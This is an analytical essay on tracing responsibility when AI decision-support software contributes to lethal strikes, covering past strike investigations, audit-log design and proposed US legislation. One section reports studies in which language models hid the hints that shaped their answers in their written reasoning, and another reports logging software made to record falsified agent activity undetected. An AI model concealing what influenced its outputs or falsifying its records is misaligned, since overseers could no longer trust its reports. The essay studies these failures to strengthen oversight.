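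On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Drone crews had followed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, for about eight hours and mistook his errands for preparations for a bombing. The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people and attributed the strike to errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law, and in December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

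| Case | Did software assess the target? | Main failures | Consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | It tracked the aircraft correctly, but people identified it | False reports that nobody checked | One letter of censure, later withdrawn |
| Patriot, 2003 (Tornado) | Yes, and wrongly | Broad criteria, missing communications, training to trust the system | No known prosecution |
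| Kunduz, 2015 | No | No list of protected sites, failed link, wrong building | 16 people disciplined, none charged |
| Kabul, 2021 | None reported | Innocent behaviour read as a plot | None |

The absence of criminal convictions is therefore not new, and AI cannot have caused it in Kunduz or Kabul. Discipline varied more. Investigators at Kunduz could point to rules and procedures that people had not followed, whereas people in Kabul apparently followed the procedures they had and still drew a terrible conclusion. An officer who approves a target from a score may be in the same position as the people in Kabul if no rule sets a minimum score or what else to check.

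These four cases are unrepresentative because each strike drew intense publicity or killed allied servicemen. A strike on an unknown family in a remote village would probably have received much less scrutiny.

### Heller and Bo on the existing gap

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) uses the existing gap to defend autonomous weapons. He accepts that such a weapon will sometimes kill civilians in a way nobody intended or foresaw, and that nobody will then be criminally responsible. But he argues that the same is true when a soldier honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, or a drone operator mistakes mourners at a funeral for fighters. An accountability gap is therefore an objection to machines only if they make the gap larger than it is with human soldiers.

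Heller also doubts that involving more people widens the responsibility gap, since one guilty person is enough to close it. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it did not know it could do this, but the programmer did, and Heller says the programmer could be convicted of aiding and abetting. The charge would probably have to be perpetration, since the officer committed no crime to abet. Even so, involving more people means that more people might have known about the danger.

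The argument applies easily to decision support. An officer misled by a list is in much the same legal position as one misled by a blurred video. For Heller, the important question is how often each kind of error happens. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, which leaves plenty of room for machines to do better.

Bo rejects the comparison, arguing that human and machine errors can no longer be separated cleanly. People label the training data and choose the target profiles, and the software then shapes what other people decide. She adds that nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors to use as a benchmark. Heller's footnotes partly support this, since another estimate he cites there attributes 50 per cent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification.

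Her second objection is that an existing gap is a reason to change things, not a standard for new technology to meet. She blames the gap partly on law aimed mainly at intended harm, and partly on a lack of political will and a belief that some mistakes are inevitable. Targeting already passes through so many stages that everyone involved can believe the fault lay elsewhere, and AI adds more stages.

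Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the comparison of error rates is an empirical question. He says that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that a state that wants to use a machine must show that the machine complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He concedes that software such as Lavender gives cause for concern, but argues that a system which helped soldiers identify targets more accurately would enable their judgement rather than hamper it. He does not return to the accountability gap in this reply.

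The disagreement is partly about how to measure the gap. Suppose an army without AI makes 20 mistaken strikes in a year and someone answers for five of them. With AI it makes ten, but the errors are harder to trace and someone answers for only one. The number of mistaken strikes that nobody answers for has fallen from 15 to nine, which Heller could count as progress. But a bereaved family's chance of seeing anyone answer has fallen from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. Reducing deaths matters more than raising that chance, but an army could do both if it investigated properly. Heller is right that the gap is no special objection to machines, but that doesn't make it acceptable, as Bo rightly argues.

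### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality, and to prosecute or extradite them. The First Additional Protocol requires commanders to report breaches by their forces. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, customary law requires states to investigate all war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces.

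The duty to investigate covers suspected crimes, and an honest mistake is generally not a crime. An army that decides early that a strike was a mistake may therefore see no need for a criminal investigation, even though often only an investigation can show whether the mistake was honest. In Kabul, a senior general publicly called the strike "righteous" before anyone had established whom it had killed.

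Under guidelines that the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy published in 2019, an effective investigation should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt. Independence requires at least that the investigator not answer to anyone whose decisions are in question. A thorough investigation includes interviews with survivors and witnesses, which militaries often neglect after air strikes. Delay weakens an investigation because memories fade and staff move to other posts.

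Even an adequate investigation may end without a charge. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, and the strike killed many civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were present. A father who had lost two sons complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2021 that Germany had investigated adequately. The court did not give him anyone to blame, but it checked whether the official explanation rested on a real inquiry. The families from Minab have no such check while the Pentagon's report stays closed.

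### The American civilian harm programme

American law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, with uniform standards for recording and investigating allegations whether or not anyone suspects a crime. The plan for carrying this out dates from August 2022 and followed press reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, as Just Security recounts. It contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by the end of September 2025.

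The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had fully met none of the objectives. By February 2025 it had made real progress, despite slow hiring and poor guidance from senior leaders. That month two senior officials proposed abolishing or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports commands in this work. No decision had been announced by April 2026, but offices acted as if one had been. The steering committee stopped meeting, staff left or moved to other work, and the Army stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm.

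Several of the findings bear directly on tracing responsibility:

- Most commands had set up cells to assess reports of civilian harm, but only a few had practised using them, and their staff lacked training.
- Guidance from the Joint Staff did not include minimum standards for an assessment, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult.
- The Joint Staff had not standardised how certain an approver must be before treating a target as positively identified. It replied that the plan had never required this.
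- The army had reopened a school for "red teams", people who challenge a plan's assumptions, but then halted funding for its instructors.

The lack of a standard of certainty is a particular problem for AI-generated assessments. If one command accepts a confidence score of 70 and another requires 90, investigators will struggle to judge whether an approver who acted on 80 was careless. A red team might have questioned the interpretation of Ahmadi's errands in Kabul, and could also ask why five checks on a clinic all relied on one record.

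The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, answered that the department was complying with the law and needed no plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general disagreed. In a July letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), members of Congress asked whether Central Command had finished its own policy on civilian harm, which was still a draft in February 2025, before it attacked Iran.

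The Intercept (2026) reported that on the day the findings came out, the commander of the war on Iran said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The article suggested that the database could have helped. It might have eventually, but the inspector general noted that the version users tested did not yet work. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the whole report a "whitewash" that understated the damage.

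Staff numbers affect how quickly the military can assess reports of civilian harm. US forces reportedly struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours in Iran. If one in 50 of those targets led to a credible report of civilian harm, and each report took three working days to assess, the 40 reports would need 120 days of work. Ten people could finish in 12 working days, but one person, reportedly all that is left of Central Command's team, would need almost six months.

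Such a staff shortage would probably not stop an inquiry into a strike as notorious as Minab, for which the military can appoint a special investigator. It would instead affect inquiries into strikes that few people outside the area hear about. Adding staff would not by itself make senior officers willing to punish anyone, as the Vincennes case showed. But without an assessment of the strike, nobody can tell whether a death resulted from a wrong score, an old record or an officer's carelessness, and the military may never learn that it hit the wrong person.

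## What a record must contain to show who did what

Fogarty's investigators could tell which reports aboard the Vincennes were false because the ship's computers had recorded the airliner's true altitude. Someone investigating a strike that relied on AI would need a wider record, since the error may come from a database entry several years old or a setting that a contractor changed last week. Engineers and legal scholars have proposed several kinds of record, mostly for civilian systems such as loan software, robots and office assistants, so their proposals need some adapting for targeting.

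### Traceability, reviewability and the black box

A decision chain is traceable if an investigator can reconstruct who and what contributed to a decision, and how. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, treats traceability as a way to put accountability into practice. Traceability requires records of how a system worked and of how and why people built it. In the clinic case, a software log would show that the summary screen left out the review date. By Kroll's standard, investigators would also need the developer's reason for leaving it out and the name of whoever accepted the design.

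Armies may lack even the technical half of such a record. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tests the Pentagon's rules for buying software on an imagined targeting programme and finds that they only partly cover traceability. After a targeting failure, the programme's staff might be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack on the code, poisoned training data, a compromised model or a faulty component from another supplier.

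*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes its approach from English administrative law, under which judges review the decisions of public bodies. They generally ask whether officials followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. Officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and they may take advice but not hand the whole decision to someone else. A judge can check this without understanding how a model works, by looking at what went into it, what came out and what the official did next. In the clinic case, a judge could discover this way that the commander never considered the age of the database entry, which was relevant.

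Cobbe and colleagues want records from four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it, and investigating it. For the decision-making stage, they insist on recording what actually happens, because practice often differs from written procedure, as it reportedly did with Lavender. They also warn of "unwitting opacity", when staff don't think to record something about the organisation that later matters. The decision to allow five minutes for each nomination could easily go unrecorded in this way.

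In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. The box stores the robot's sensor data, motor commands and decisions, all with dates and times. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. The box must also contain the name and contact details of a responsible person.

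Parts of the draft would suit targeting badly. It makes recording the reason for a decision optional, and it overwrites the oldest entries once the box is full. In the clinic case, the important event was a review that should have happened years before the strike. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, which would certainly include targeting. Unlike a robot, a decision support system also affects the world through people, so its recorder would have to capture what they saw and did.

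### One target nomination, field by field

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, lists five questions that an auditor must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on information missing from the log, nobody can decide from the log whether people obeyed the rule, however many other events it records. Suppose an army forbids strikes based on target entries that nobody has reviewed for a year. If the log omits the review date, an auditor cannot use it to determine whether the clinic strike broke that rule.

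The table sets out a possible record for the clinic nomination, combining these proposals.

| Field | What it would hold | Question about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Source data and their age | The database entry, its last review, the drone video, and a list of every database searched | Should someone have doubted the evidence, and did several checks rely on one source? |
| Model version and settings | The exact version, the score needed for nomination, and who chose it | Did the fault lie with the developer or with whoever changed the settings? |
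| Prompt and output | The user's full request and the list that came back | Did the user steer the software towards this target? |
| Stated confidence | The score, and how closely the case resembled those in testing | Was it reasonable to rely on the score? |
| Conflicting information | Each item, and whether it appeared on each person's screen | Could this person have known? |
| Views | Who opened which page, and for how long | Did they use the chance to find out? |
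| Edits | The text before and after each change, and who made it | Who introduced an error or removed a warning? |
| Dissent | Any objection, and who received it | Who had a warning, and who tried to stop the strike? |
| Approval and reasons | Who approved which version of the file, when and why | Who made the decision, and what did they believe? |

The record must give the reason for each setting as well as its value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes storing approvals, waivers and the reasons for them with the technical data, whereas many organisations leave them in emails. If Lavender's users lowered the threshold because commanders wanted more targets, such an entry would name the person who agreed to the change.

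A confidence score shown alone can mislead. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example from a flood rescue, in which software predicts that a boat's route will succeed, with a score of 0.92. The same record lists the situation's unfamiliarity as 0.82, above the permitted limit, so the system holds the boat back and requests a drone to check the route. An officer would have a good excuse for trusting the 0.92 only if they had not seen the second number.

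Viewing times are better evidence that an approver did not read a file than that they did. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 83 words in 20 seconds, so an approver who had a ten-page file open for only 20 seconds did not read it. If the file was open for ten minutes, the approver may have spent that time reading it or talking on the telephone.

The approval has to refer to a particular version of the file. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm whose AI agent emails a document to a journalist after a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window. The click shows only that somebody using that account confirmed something, but the firm's policy requires a permission, stored on a separate server, that names the recipient and identifies the exact attachment. The equivalent for a strike would name the coordinates and identify the file that the commander saw, so that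 nobody could later attach the approval to a different building or a tidier version of the file. Even this would not show what the commander understood, as Zhao acknowledges.

### How a hash-linked log exposes changes

After a strike, the people with access to the log may also have the most reason to change it. Many of the new proposals therefore link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical design:

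1. The software gives each new entry a sequence number.
2. It computes a hash from three things together: the previous entry's hash, the sequence number and the contents of the new entry.
3. It stores this hash with the entry, and the next entry's hash will depend on it.
4. An auditor later recomputes every hash from the beginning and looks for the first one that doesn't match.

The hash of entry n is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ), where H is the hash function. In a simplified example, each entry has a three-digit code, and its hash is the last three digits of (7 × the previous hash + the code), with 0 as the previous hash for the first entry. After the strike, someone alters the second entry, which changes its code from 905 to 906.

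| Entry | Code | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyst opens the file | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2. Screen displays a warning | 905, changed to 906 | 789 | 790 |
| 3. Commander approves | 338 | 861 | 868 |

The auditor finds the first mismatch at entry 2. If the forger also replaces 789 with 790, the mismatch moves to entry 3, and so on to the end. (With so few possible codes, a forger could easily find a different text that also has the code 905, but real hash functions make such a match practically impossible to find.)

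Someone with full control of the system can recompute all the later hashes too, and the forged log will pass the test. It also passes if they cut off the last few entries. The remedy is to deposit the latest hash regularly with an outside body. If an inspector holds the hash 861, a log that ends in 868 is not the original. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without such a deposit, anyone relying on the log still has to trust the organisation that runs it.

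Hashes cannot reveal an event that was never logged, or show that an entry was true when it was written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with a program that runs an AI agent and records what the agent does. They added a hash chain and then made the program write false records, leaving out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check all 28 times. Another widely used program saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with it.

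Careful reading did not reliably detect alterations either. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, a panel of people flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the untouched originals. Comparing each record with a second one, kept by separate software that saw the messages passing to and from the model, worked far better. In the main test, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

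An army could get a second record from its launch units, which keep their own log of every missile fired, separate from the targeting software. Suppose the army states that a person approved every strike in March, and the launch units recorded 1,000 strikes. If a complete approval log contains only 999 matching approvals, the statement is false. Zhao shows that such a statement is harder to prove than to disprove, because one unapproved strike refutes it, while supporting it requires evidence that no strike went unrecorded. If part of the approval log is missing and no other record covers the gap, nobody can tell whether the statement is true.

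### The clinic strike, recorded twice

Suppose that a few months before the clinic strike, a second analyst looked at street photographs and wrote a note saying that the building now had a clinic's sign.

In the first version of events, the software found this note and displayed it beside the coordinates. The log shows that the note was on the first analyst's screen for three minutes, in the lawyer's file, and on the commander's screen for 40 seconds. Nobody opened the photographs or recorded an objection. The commander typed "Validated by staff" as the reason for approval.

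In the second version, the note is in a tool that isn't linked to the targeting software, as reportedly happened at Minab. The log lists three databases that the software searched, contains no conflicting information, and is otherwise the same as in the first version.

| Person | Note displayed and ignored | Note in an unconnected tool |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the note | Did the job | At fault only if they knew that targeting staff could not see it and told nobody |
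| First analyst | Mainly to blame, for forwarding the file with the conflict unresolved | Not to blame for missing the note, but still has to explain why they never opened the full record |
| Lawyer | At fault for not asking about the note | Not at fault for missing the note |
| Commander | To blame if the note was easy to see | Not to blame for missing the note, unless they knew that the tools were separate |
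| Official in charge of connecting the tools | Did the job | Mainly to blame, if they knew of the problem and could have fixed it |

The commander in the first version can't claim that the information was unavailable. That might help a prosecutor prove recklessness, but the display proves only that the commander could have read the note. If the commander had typed a fuller reason, such as "Sign looks old, vans fit militia use", the court would know that they had read the note and would only have to decide whether they honestly believed what they typed.

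In the second version, investigators who examine only the nomination's own record will find no warning and may conclude that nobody could have known about the clinic. The most useful field is then the list of databases searched, because investigators can compare it with a list of all the tools the army owns and search any that were left out. This requires somebody to keep records compatible across departments. For systems in which several AI agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives that task to whoever operates the software that coordinates them. In an army, that would be the office that runs the targeting platform, which may have no authority over another agency's tools.

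### Reasons written by a model

The reasons a language model writes for ranking a building highly may not be what caused the ranking, so storing them in the record may not explain the nomination. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that such reasons often differ from what caused the output. In one experiment, researchers inserted a suggested answer into a question. The models usually adopted it and wrote a justification, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

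Both models date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. These rates are uncertain, because different methods of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An investigator who has only the final answer may therefore miss what influenced it.

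In a targeting cell, a prompt might include a remark such as "the colonel thinks this is a signals post". The remark could lead the model to rank the building highly, even if the model cites vans in the video as its reason. The stored prompt would be better evidence than the model's stored reasons, because investigators could remove the remark, run the model again and see whether the ranking changed.

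Barez and colleagues consider written reasoning useful for communication and for monitoring models, provided that nobody treats it as a sufficient explanation without further tests. Research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. The record of a nomination should therefore store the written reasons as one more output of the software. They are good evidence of what the commander read and may have relied on, even if they don't reliably show why the model ranked the building as it did.

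Running the model again may not reproduce the original list, because many language models choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can change the result. The model may also be unavailable. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, for example, so an inquiry a year later might have no copy to test. An army can reduce these problems by keeping the model and its settings. Investigators could then run the prompt 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. If the clinic appeared near the top of 85 lists in the first set and 10 in the second, the remark probably mattered, but investigators would still need the stored output to know what the software produced on the day.

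### Self-protection and unread logs

People who know that investigators may read an entry will write it with those readers in mind. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, mostly in business. Twenty-three said staff had tried to evade or resist record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

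A hash-linked log with an outside deposit would expose changes like those. It would not stop a commander from typing "all feasible precautions taken" for every strike, or an analyst from raising doubts by telephone because a written objection might harm a career. Investigators could still compare the commander's phrase with the viewing times, and the same phrase on 300 approvals in a row is evidence of how carefully the commander worked. What the analyst said by telephone is harder to recover, so an army that wants to know about dissent has to protect the people who record it.

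The survey also offers some support for keeping records. Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive, and some reported that staff had become more careful. If an analyst opens the full record because the log will show whether they did, the log may prevent deaths like those in the clinic, as well as help to explain any that occur.

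A more basic problem is that the log may go unread. *Toward a Normative Approach for Forensicability* (Kafali, Singh and Williams, 2016) observes that most systems have no automated process for inspecting logs after misuse, and that too many entries can overwhelm analysts. If each of 1,000 nominations in a day produced 200 entries, reading them all at five seconds each would take one person about 278 hours.

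Cobbe and colleagues share this worry and reject indiscriminate recording because it can bury important facts and expose private data. They would first ask who is likely to demand an account and what that body needs to know. A court might need the commander's reasons, while an engineer needs the error messages. Software can also filter the records before anyone reads them. A search for approvals given in under 30 seconds despite a conflicting note could reduce a day's 200,000 entries to a handful of cases, which an officer outside the targeting cell could read the next morning.

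Secrecy limits who can read the record. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), guidance for US national security agencies, recommends tracing how users behave as well as how systems are built and operated. It also warns that an adversary with access to the audit tools might learn how an algorithm works and how to defeat it. This risk is a reason to restrict access to the record, but not to leave it empty or withhold it from a cleared investigator.

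Recording all this would take time, which commanders might object to, but probably much less than reviewing the nominations does. Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions before they took effect and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. At that rate, 200 recorded actions would add about 1.7 seconds to a nomination, though a targeting platform on a poor battlefield connection could be slower. Typing a reason takes longer, perhaps half a minute, which adds up to more than eight hours of staff time for 1,000 nominations. That is about a tenth of the 83 hours that review already requires at five minutes per nomination.

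The army would also have to decide what happens when logging fails, for example because the storage is full. The security course COMP.SEC.100 at Tampere University in Finland presents this as a choice between overwriting old entries and halting the system until logging works again. Halting could leave troops under fire without support. A compromise would be to let urgent strikes go ahead with a handwritten record and postpone planned ones, since an hour's delay usually matters little for a building that has been on a target list for five years.

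## Documentation and audit rules proposed and adopted

Armies could start keeping such records now, but few rules require them to. No treaty in force requires a state to log how software contributed to a strike, and most existing rules are policies that defence ministries wrote for themselves. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed making some of these duties law.

### Existing military policy

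The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds possible targets, points them out to an operator or ranks those the operator has selected. The directive requires that the department's own staff be able to audit the technology and data sources in these weapons. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a platform such as Maven, which runs on ordinary computers and passes coordinates to a separate crew, arguably is not one. Such a platform may still have more influence over who dies than a missile that picks out a ship in a convoy, which is clearly a weapon.

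The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, require all its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology well enough for their role and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. This principle would cover the software in the clinic case, but it doesn't specify what to record about a strike, how long to keep the record or who must check it.

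A defence secretary can also rewrite the principles without a vote in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would limit this power. The bill would bind AI in weapons to the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", shortly before the present administration took office, and would require the Pentagon to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect.

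According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Investigators could learn from such an assessment how a model performed in tests, but not what it showed a commander at a particular time.

The British policy, JSP 936 (November 2024), applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, including decision support. Project teams must assess and document a system's ethical risks, and the riskiest projects need higher-level approval. Each main part of the defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for AI. Under a policy like this, somebody would have had to consider how the clinic software could mislead its users before the army adopted it, and investigators could later read that assessment. But JSP 936 is mainly about approving systems, not individual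 strikes, and the ministry itself checks compliance.

### What the American bills would require

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, hoping to influence the annual defence authorisation bill. The table compares the proposals that deal most directly with records and responsibility. The entries are based on a comparison by Just Security, except those for the HALO Act and section 1524. A dash means the comparison lists no specific rule.

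| Proposal | What must be recorded | Who is accountable | Who may inspect | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | A designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Pentagon staff with clearance; committees of Congress receive reports | The Pentagon must stop using the system, though the bill is inconsistent on this |
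| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Documentation for high-consequence uses of AI | – | Auditors of those uses; Congress receives notice, sometimes late | – |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Records of targeting decisions | Commanders and operators | – | – |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Failures of autonomous weapons and military AI | Commanders and operators | Reviewers, before development and before use | – |
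| Senate defence bill, section 1653 | – | A human chain of command, under rules the defence secretary would write | – | – |
| House defence bill, section 1502 | Incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | – | – | – |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | Left to the Pentagon | The commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end the use of force | Left to the Pentagon; committees of Congress receive reports | No penalty; reports must list any systems restricted or suspended |

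The HALO Act has the most detailed requirements. It would require records "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance". These would probably have to include the date of a database entry, since nobody could judge compliance with the duty to verify without it. The bill doesn't specifically mention objections or the approver's reasons, but it would require the Pentagon to give everyone who works with military AI a way to report concerns, anonymously where appropriate. An analyst who thought five minutes was too short for each nomination could use it.

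Another requirement would make the system give operators timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of its data. This might have saved the people in the clinic, since a summary screen that omitted the date of the last review would probably not comply.

The designated commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. This could be a general who is several levels above the approver and controls the staffing and the time allowed for each review. Naming this officer would make it harder to turn a junior approver into a moral crumple zone. But the bill also requires the designated commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", and no general could judge a thousand targets in a day. The Pentagon could designate a commander for a whole class of engagements, but the general would then in practice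 judge the rules for approving targets rather than each target.

The bill would make this officer accountable under military and international law no matter how much AI had contributed to choosing the target. Investigators would know whom to question first, although the mens rea required for a war crime would not change.

### Whether the bills cover software that only advises

Like the directive, the HALO Act applies only to weapon systems, specifically autonomous and semi-autonomous ones that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets. Its main requirements, including those on records, do not apply to any system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. The software in the clinic case ranked its targets, so it would not qualify for this exemption. But a supplier could sell the same product as two programs, one to identify targets and another to rank them. The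 mandatory record might then begin with the ranking and omit the earlier step, in which the software matched the old entry to the drone video.

Semi-autonomous weapons that cannot operate autonomously would also not need the bill's advance review, in which senior officials check, among other things, that a system has secure logging. They would still need to keep logs, but the bill's review procedure would not require anyone to verify the logging before the weapons entered service.

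Section 1524 of the House bill before the U.S. Congress has a better definition. It covers AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force and expressly includes target development, so it plainly covers Maven. The bill's drafters listed these systems separately from weapons, which suggests that they did not trust the existing directive to cover them.

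The duties in section 1524 are much vaguer. The Pentagon would have a year to revise its policies, including the directive, and would have to set "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability". The Pentagon would decide what was appropriate, so it could require a full record of every nomination or only the name of the approver. It would also have to review approved systems periodically and train people in "calibrated reliance" on AI, meaning that they trust a system as far as its performance warrants. The best law would combine the scope of section 1524 with the records that the HALO Act requires.

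Section 1647 of the Senate bill also covers AI used in targeting. According to Just Security, it would require that commanders or operators be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", ensure that its use is lawful, and understand the context in which it operates. The section would sort systems into two tiers by the human judgement needed to limit the danger to civilians and US personnel. The bill would also require training in questioning and overriding the output of military AI.

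Section 1647 would create a repository of failures, but it would include an event only if someone recognised it as a failure of the system. The software in the clinic case worked as its developer intended, so its operators might have classified the strike as an intelligence error and left it out. Just Security notes that few of the proposals specifically require reporting of civilian harm or excessive trust in AI. A repository that recorded deaths, whatever their cause, would be more useful for tracing responsibility.

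The Senate Armed Services Committee did seek restraint, but Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it also largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Section 1547 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the defence bill, would send electronic intelligence about important enemy systems directly to the units and platforms that attack them. The Pentagon would have 120 days to demonstrate a "highly automated" process that runs from detecting a target to engaging it. If information reaches weapons faster, approvers may have less time for the judgement that section 1647 is meant to protect.

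### Enforcement and the compromise bill

Only the HALO Act would clearly require the Pentagon to stop using a system that broke the rules. It would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the defence secretary would then have another 180 days to review the systems already in use. He would have to "immediately cease all use" of any he could not certify. But he would also have to send Congress any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation", and another section calls for reports every six months on non-compliant systems still in the field. A secretary who wanted to keep using such a system would surely rely on these passages.

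The bill provides no penalty for an officer who fails to keep a record or for an official who certifies a system falsely. Other laws might apply. For example, a service member who neglected a recording duty could be charged with dereliction. Congress would more likely respond to a breach by the Pentagon with political measures, such as a hearing or a limit on its funds. Such measures can be weak, as the dispute over the unpublished Minab report shows.

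Some of these ideas had entered the defence bills by the summer. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Senate version also prohibited autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and it allowed no waiver. Senator Elissa Slotkin's original bill would have let the defence secretary waive this prohibition in extraordinary circumstances, provided the weapon made no more errors than trained human operators.

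On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own June bill and the bill the House passed on 22 July. The House's text of the same date is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Aviation Week reported that some disagreements remained (*NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026).

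The Senate committee's bill would have written a standard of human responsibility for AI into law and required reviews of each system. The House bill would mostly have specified which subjects the Pentagon's revised policy must cover. The directive update that President Trump ordered in June need not meet the requirements listed in section 1524 unless that section becomes law.

### The international level

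International negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons. The states that agreed in November to continue the Geneva talks decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a binding treaty. Even if they agree on one, an army could comply with it without recording how its software chose the targets that people approve.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain. It affirmed that international law applies to all stages of a military AI system's life and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. The resolution covers decision support as well as weapons, but it is not binding and does not require record-keeping.

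The REAIM summits, a series of conferences on responsible military AI, also cover decision support. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a document stating that responsibility can never pass to machines. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration whose principles included clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign.

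The United States launched its own political declaration on military AI at the first summit in 2023. States that endorse it agree to make the methods, data sources and documentation of their military AI auditable by their own defence personnel. Like the Pentagon's similar traceability principle, this commitment leaves outsiders dependent on what an army chooses to tell them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. For decision-support systems, it has urged armed forces to leave legal judgements to humans and allow them enough time to decide. Human Rights Watch also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, preferably negotiated in a forum where a few states cannot veto it. It has asked Congress to examine the role of AI in the Minab strike. That examination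 would do more than a treaty to establish responsibility for the strike, because it would concern particular decisions and files.

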